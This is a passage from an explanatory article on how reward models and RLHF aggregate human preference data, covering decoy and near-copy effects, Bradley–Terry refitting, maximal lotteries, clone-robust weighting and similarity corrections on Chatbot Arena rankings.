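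The paper explains the reversal through a model in which the decoy changes the responses' ranks on each attribute. As a simplified illustration, suppose a rater gives 55% of the weight to brevity and 45% to thoroughness, and a response earns one point on an attribute for each response it beats. C beats D by 0.55 to 0.45. Now suppose we add a padded decoy that is longer and less thorough than D, but more thorough than C. D beats the decoy on both attributes, which raises its score to 1.45, while C beats it only on brevity and rises to 1.10. D now wins, although the rater's priorities haven't changed. A reward model that scores each response separately can't represent this, because the value of D depends on which other responses are available.

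*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found the opposite of the attraction effect in Jev, a commercial AI model that chooses a label for a piece of text. The pre-registered study added a label to the menu and measured the change in the odds between the correct label and a rival. Under the attraction effect, adding a label that resembled the rival would have shifted the odds towards the rival. Instead, similar labels took choices from the label they resembled, as correlated utilities would imply.

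On BANKING77, a dataset of customers' banking queries, adding a clone changed Jev's top choice on 15% of items, compared with 5–6% for other added labels. On contested items, the figures were 31% and 14–16%. Replacing the labels' names with neutral ones and moving the original text into the descriptions didn't reduce the effect, so matching names can't fully explain it.

This is only indirect evidence about language models that judge answers, because Jev was choosing labels, and a label that resembles a rival is not necessarily an inferior version of it. A closer test would have judges choose between C and D+, then among C, D and D+. If adding D increased the share of judges choosing D+, that would contradict every random utility model. An unchanged share would be harder to interpret, because D could take some choices from D+ by being similar to it and attract others to D+ by making it look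 better in comparison, and the two effects could cancel out.

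## Ranking responses added after training

Wrong odds or shares matter less to a developer who only needs to rank responses, for example to decide whether a new version of a model should replace the old one. But the same raters' choices can produce different rankings of the same responses, depending on how the developer counts those choices.

### Three rankings of the same responses

The head-to-head majority ranks one response above another if more than half the raters prefer it when they see only those two. The share ranking orders responses by how often raters pick each one from the full menu. A response's average win rate is its mean probability of beating each of the others in a pair, and ranking by it gives the same order as the Borda count. The table applies all three methods to the running example.

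| Ranking | C, D and D′ | C, D and D+ |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head majority | D and D′ tied, then C | D+, D, C |
| Share of the full menu | C (40%), then D and D′ (30% each) | D+ (54%), C (40%), D (6%) |
| Average win rate | D and D′ (55% each), then C (40%) | D+ (75%), C (40%), D (35%) |

C has the largest share of the menu with D′, even though D beats C head to head. The average win rate in that menu ranks D above C, as the majority does. In the menu with D+, D still beats C by 60 to 40, but its 10–90 loss to D+ pulls its average win rate below C's.

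Which of the three rankings is correct depends on the purpose. A laboratory choosing which of two candidate answers to show users probably wants the head-to-head majority. If a product shows several drafts and lets the user pick, its designers care about shares. The average win rate measures how a response does against a typical competitor, so it depends on which responses it is compared with.

### Where a frozen model puts a new response

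When a response is added, a frozen model keeps the old responses in the same order and places the new one by its score. The model can match a ranking that includes the new response only if that ranking also keeps the old responses in the same order.

The head-to-head majority meets this requirement because adding other responses doesn't change the result between C and D, which is the same stability that Arrow's condition requires. A frozen model that gives D+ any score above 0.405 gets the majority order of D+, D and C right, even though no score for D+ could match both of its win rates. The model can still fail if majorities form a cycle. If a new response beat D but lost to C, its score would have to be above D's and below C's, which is impossible because D already scores above C.

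A frozen model can't rank the responses correctly by share in either menu. C's share overtakes D's when D′ or D+ is added, but the model still scores D above C. To rank by share, a developer would have to calculate the shares with a nested or mixed model. The frozen model's ranking matches the ranking by average win rate when D′ is added, but not when D+ is added.

Even predicting the majority order requires a score for the new response that is accurate enough to rank it correctly. The highest-scoring of many new responses is less likely to have such a score, because picking the top score favours responses that the model overrates.

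### Why refitting follows the average win rate

Retraining on comparisons that include the new response can reorder the old responses, as it did when green was added to red and blue. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if the training pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate.

The proof is short if each response has its own free score. At the minimum of the log loss, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. If raters compare every pair equally often, this gives one equation for each response a:

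sum over b of P(a preferred to b) = sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The left side adds up a's actual win rates, and the right side adds up the win rates that the scores predict. If we add half a win to both sides for a contest between a and itself, the right side becomes the same increasing function of r(a) for every response. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score.

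Suppose raters compare each pair of C, D and D+ equally often. With C's score set to 0, the refitted scores are about 1.03 for D+ and −0.15 for D. Adding D+ puts D below C, although 60% of raters still prefer D to C.

| Pair | Actual preference | Refitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| D+ over C | 60% | 74% |
| D+ over D | 90% | 76% |
| D over C | 60% | 46% |

The equations make each response's errors cancel across its two opponents. The model overrates D+ by 14 points against C and underrates it by 14 points against D. More votes in the same proportions would not change these predictions.

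The refitted ranking of C and D depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare D+ with D half as often as they compare each of them with C, so that 20% of all comparisons are between the two near-copies, C and D get equal scores. With a smaller proportion, D stays above C. If raters compare D+ with D twice as often as they compare each with C, D's score falls to −0.28. A laboratory that tests a new version mainly against its predecessor could therefore push the predecessor below competitors that it beats.

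Unequal pair frequencies can also make the Bradley–Terry order differ from the order by average win rate. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that predicts what happens when a robot pushes an object. They calculated the best Bradley–Terry fit to comparisons between possible outcomes, drawing most candidates from the model's own predictions. The two orders differed in 107 of 153 test conditions. In RLHF, the policy also produces some kinds of responses far more often than others, so the result for uniform pair frequencies is only a rough guide there.

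### How strongly raters care

The average win rate also leaves out how much a response matters to the people who prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare it with expected utility, the average of raters' utilities for a response. The average win rate instead averages the fraction of competing responses that each rater likes less. If a rater's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, this fraction rises steeply with utility in the middle of the curve and flattens at both ends. A rater who likes a response enormously therefore adds little more to its average than one who likes it a lot.

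In one example, low-income students are a minority who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, which are US government grants for students in financial need. A model trained on pairwise preferences gives that information too little weight.

Developers can't always fix this by collecting more comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that no algorithm can reliably recover raters' average scores from pairwise data, even with unlimited comparisons and only two raters and two responses. For example, if two raters each choose D over C 55% of the time, D's average score is 0.20 higher than C's. If one rater instead chooses D 99.99% of the time and the other 10.01%, D's average score is 3.5 higher, although the two together still choose D 55% of the time.

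### Removing an option reversed a trained policy

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether a reversal in the fitted scores also appears in a language model's behaviour. They used the colour preferences described earlier, in which blue beats both other colours head to head but red has the highest average win rate. They generated 2,048 comparisons from these preferences and trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour.

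With all three colours in the data, standard RLHF produced a policy that almost always answered red. When the researchers removed green, the policy almost always answered blue.

The switch was so complete partly because training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring response, even when its lead is small. The researchers note that the policy gives one answer nearly all the probability only if the penalty for drifting from the original model is negligible. A stronger penalty would have made the switch less extreme, but only by keeping the policy closer to the original model.

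They propose replacing scores with a maximal lottery, a voting rule that assigns a probability to each option. Let m(a, b) be the fraction of raters who prefer a to b minus the fraction who prefer b to a. A lottery π is maximal if, for every other lottery π′,

sum over a and b of π(a) · m(a, b) · π′(b) ≥ 0.

If one response is drawn from π and another from any other lottery, raters are at least as likely to prefer the one from π as the other. An option that beats every other head to head gets all the probability. A policy trained by self-play to approximate this rule answered blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle among the three colours, the policy chose each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

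In the running example, the maximal lottery always picks D+ from C, D and D+, and D if D+ is unavailable. From C, D and D′, it can split its picks between D and D′ in any way but never picks C. The rule therefore protects the majority's choice from near-copies, but the 40% of raters who want brevity never get a concise answer.

Computing a maximal lottery also requires a new response's margins against the other responses, not just a score. A network could predict these margins from pairs of responses. Such a network can represent both of D+'s win rates, but it has to generalize to new pairs rather than new responses. The colour experiment doesn't test that generalization, because every answer was one of three known words.

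### Training on the majority's choice

A smaller change is to keep the Bradley–Terry model but alter its labels. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests collecting several votes on each pair and recording only which response won the majority. A response's average win rate then becomes the fraction of opponents it beats, and ranking by that fraction is called the Copeland rule. For C, D and D+, the fractions are 0, one half and 1, so the refitted model ranks them D+, D, C, as the majority does.

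However, the scores no longer give meaningful odds, because the data record both a 60–40 split and a 90–10 split as a unanimous win. If the majorities form a consistent order, training also needs a penalty or early stopping to keep the scores finite.

Xiao and colleagues argue that much real preference data already has this form, since developers usually collect at most one label per pair. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite the failures in theory. But a single label records one rater's choice, which may not be the majority's. If one rater judged each pair among C, D and D+, all three labels would match the majority only 32% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9). A reward model could average out these errors by learning from similar responses on other prompts. It would then fit something closer to win rates, so the average-win-rate result would again be the better guide.

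### Near-copies in the training data

Every copy of a response counts as another opponent in the average win rate, so even exact copies can change the order of responses. Suppose the training data contain C, D and D+, along with rewordings of C that all raters find equal to it. Raters compare every pair equally often, and every version of C has a score of 0.

| Versions of C | Score of D+ | Score of D | Fitted order of C and D |
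|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | −0.15 | C above D |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0 | tied |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 | D above C |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.27 | D above C |

The rows differ only in how many times the same concise answer appears. Each extra version gives D another opponent that it beats 60% of the time, so its heavy loss to D+ counts for less. Adding rewordings of D+ would instead push D further down.

Copies do no such harm when the pairwise odds obey the product rule, as they do for C, D and D′.

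Procaccia and colleagues define a property that would avoid this problem. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance, there is a distance such that when someone adds a new response within that distance of an old one, the two responses' scores differ by no more than the tolerance and no old response's score changes by more than that. The distance could be measured between the responses' embeddings. The definition assumes that win rates in the data equal those in the population before and after the addition, so it concerns which responses are in the data rather than random error in the votes.

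They prove that the usual method fails this test. It minimizes the log loss plus a penalty of (α/2) times the sum of the squared scores, where α > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty guarantees a single solution with finite scores. It changes the equation for each response to

total of actual win rates = total of predicted win rates + α · r(a).

The right side still increases with r(a), so the order still follows the average win rate, which can change when copies are added. The penalty therefore doesn't remove the problem in the table.

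The proposed solution gives less weight to responses that resemble others. A response's weight is the fraction of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Training multiplies the loss on each pair by both responses' weights, and each response's part of the penalty by its own weight.

In their illustration, possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy at a distance of 0.1 from one of the responses with weight 0.375, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original had alone. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

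Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, assuming that each rater's scores for two responses differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The fitted order then follows a weighted average win rate, in which near-copies count for less as opponents. The method can also be read as estimating the fit to data containing every possible response, with each missing response represented by its nearest neighbour.

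This protects against rewordings such as D′ better than against improved copies such as D+. When raters prefer one of two nearly identical texts 90–10, their scores change sharply over a short distance, so the tolerance may be guaranteed only at distances far smaller than the one between D and D+.

Weighting still helps in this case. Suppose the weighting treats D and D+ as near-copies and gives each a weight of 1/4, leaving 1/2 for C. The comparison between D and D+ then counts half as much as each comparison with C. With these weights, C and D tie, so D still doesn't recover the lead that 60% of raters would give it.

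The researchers also tried the method on text. They used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They built one dataset with extra near-copies and one without, then trained neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance scored highest on average in the original data, but those about art scored highest once the copies were added. The average scores barely changed under the weighted method.

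The case study shows that clones can reverse an order, but not how often they do. The researchers acknowledge that a language model simply asked to describe Paris would probably give more balanced answers. The weights depend on how the space of all possible responses is defined. The main test used a cube in the embedding space, and other choices gave similar results. For datasets where each response appears in only one comparison, the researchers suggest grouping similar responses first so that each group has enough comparisons.

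### Training on menus of more than two

Near-copies distort the ranking more when raters choose from larger menus and developers fit the softmax rule to their choices. The fitted order then depends on each response's share of the choices, which is larger when the menu contains no close substitute for it.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three responses with shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, like those of D, D′ and C. The softmax fit scores the minority's response ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 higher than each of the others, whereas a fit to pairwise votes would have scored it ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 lower. A policy trained on the scores from the menu would learn to write the kind of response that only 40% of people want.

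They also derive when this happens with random menus. Suppose that a fraction p of raters want one type of response and the rest want another, and that raters are indifferent between responses of the same type. The original policy writes the majority's type with probability u, and each menu contains m independent samples from it. As the dataset grows, RLHF produces a policy that writes only the minority's type if m is at least 3 and

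p < (u − uᵐ) / (1 − uᵐ − (1 − u)ᵐ).

The right side is the average fraction of responses that are of the majority's type, among menus that contain both types. The formula leaves out menus with only one type because they give no information about which type raters prefer. If raters choose the majority's type in these mixed menus less often than this fraction, the softmax rule ranks it below the other type. With pairs, the fraction is always one half, so the larger group's type ranks higher. The table gives the size of majority needed to avoid the failure when u = 0.8.

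| Responses per menu | Majority needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 78% |

A better original policy makes the problem worse because it fills the menus with responses that compete for the same raters. In simulations with a 60% majority and u = 0.8, policies trained on pairs consistently wrote what the majority wanted, but those trained on larger menus consistently wrote what the minority wanted. The same condition applies to direct preference optimization.

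The experiment with answers about Oppenheimer's Nobel Prize fits this account. GPT-4 simulated the raters, with instructions that favoured informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. It chose one of GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether the menu had two answers or four. In the menus of four, this was below the combined 75% that GPT-4's three answers needed to outscore the one from GPT-3.5.

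A reward model trained on 800 pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, roughly what it would achieve by always choosing GPT-4's answer. A model trained on 800 menus of four was right less than 50% of the time, worse than guessing. The published test covers only one prompt, though the researchers report similar results with other prompts.

Some methods have a related problem even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of people's preferences, scores a response by the logarithm of its probability under the policy. If people prefer detailed answers to concise ones 60–40, each detailed answer becomes 1.5 times as probable as each concise one. But if there are 10 ways to write the detailed answer and 100 ways to write the concise one, the policy writes a detailed answer only 13% of the time (15/115), even though it ranks every pair correctly. Xu and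 colleagues expect this to favour long responses in practice, because a longer message can usually be worded in more ways.

Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw shows up only a little in the usual pipeline, which fits a reward model to pairs. It matters more for products that learn from a choice among several suggestions, such as a tool that offers a customer-service agent a few possible replies.

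### How much real rankings change

On Chatbot Arena, correcting for similarity between models barely changes the ranking. Bakshi and colleagues compared rankings of the 129 models in the 2024 data with and without this correction. The rank correlation was 0.9999, no model moved by more than three places, and no two related models swapped places. Scores changed by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most. A difference of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so an 8-point change turns an even contest into about 51–49.

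Similarity of wording and style had a larger effect in the 2025 release. Correcting for it changed some models' scores by up to 21 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 53–47 split. The scores changed most for models whose answers were unlike the other models' answers.

The order on Arena is stable mainly because only about 11% of the votes are between models that are related in any way. Those votes are also far less lopsided than 90–10. In the example with D+, a third of the comparisons are between near-copies, and the order of C and D changes once that proportion passes 20%. A reward model's training data can be much more like the example than like Arena, because many of its pairs may be two samples from one policy. Arena's stability is therefore good evidence about leaderboards with many varied competitors, but weaker evidence about rankings of responses to a single prompt.

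The rank correlation is also a poor measure of how reliably closely matched models are ordered. A ranking of 129 models can be almost perfectly stable while the order of two adjacent models remains uncertain, and a new version often ranks next to the one it replaces.

### Comparing close relatives directly

When the order of two closely related models matters, the simplest solution is to ask raters to compare them. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this decision using the multipliers they estimated from Arena. A new model received a fixed number of votes, not counting ties, and they estimated its win rate against its predecessor in three ways. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

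| Votes | Against other models, plain scores | Against other models, scores corrected with k | Directly against the predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

About 260 direct votes estimate the win rate to within 3 points. Adding more votes against other models can't reduce the error of the plain scores much below 2.5 points, because the product rule is slightly wrong for relatives. The corrected scores improve with more votes, but the simulation assumes k is known exactly. Multipliers carried over from older models overcorrected in the earlier tests, so the middle column is probably too optimistic.

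The figure for direct votes is more reliable because it hardly depends on the choice model. It is close to the sampling error of a proportion, which is about 3.1 points for 260 votes on an evenly matched pair. If 44% of votes are ties, as in Arena votes between versions, a laboratory would need about 460 votes to get 260 that pick a winner.

The number of votes needed to rank two responses correctly depends on how evenly raters are split. The true split between D+ and D is 90–10, so a majority of five raters would pick the better response 99% of the time. If the split were 52–48, it would take about 1,700 votes to identify the better response with 95% reliability.

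Direct votes are practical for a release decision, which involves a few candidates. They can't replace the reward model during RLHF, where the policy keeps producing new responses and any two might need comparing. Developers can still include some comparisons between near-copies in their held-out test data. If the reward model ranks D+ above D but predicts a split near 50–50 where raters split 90–10, developers can use its ranking but not its predicted odds.
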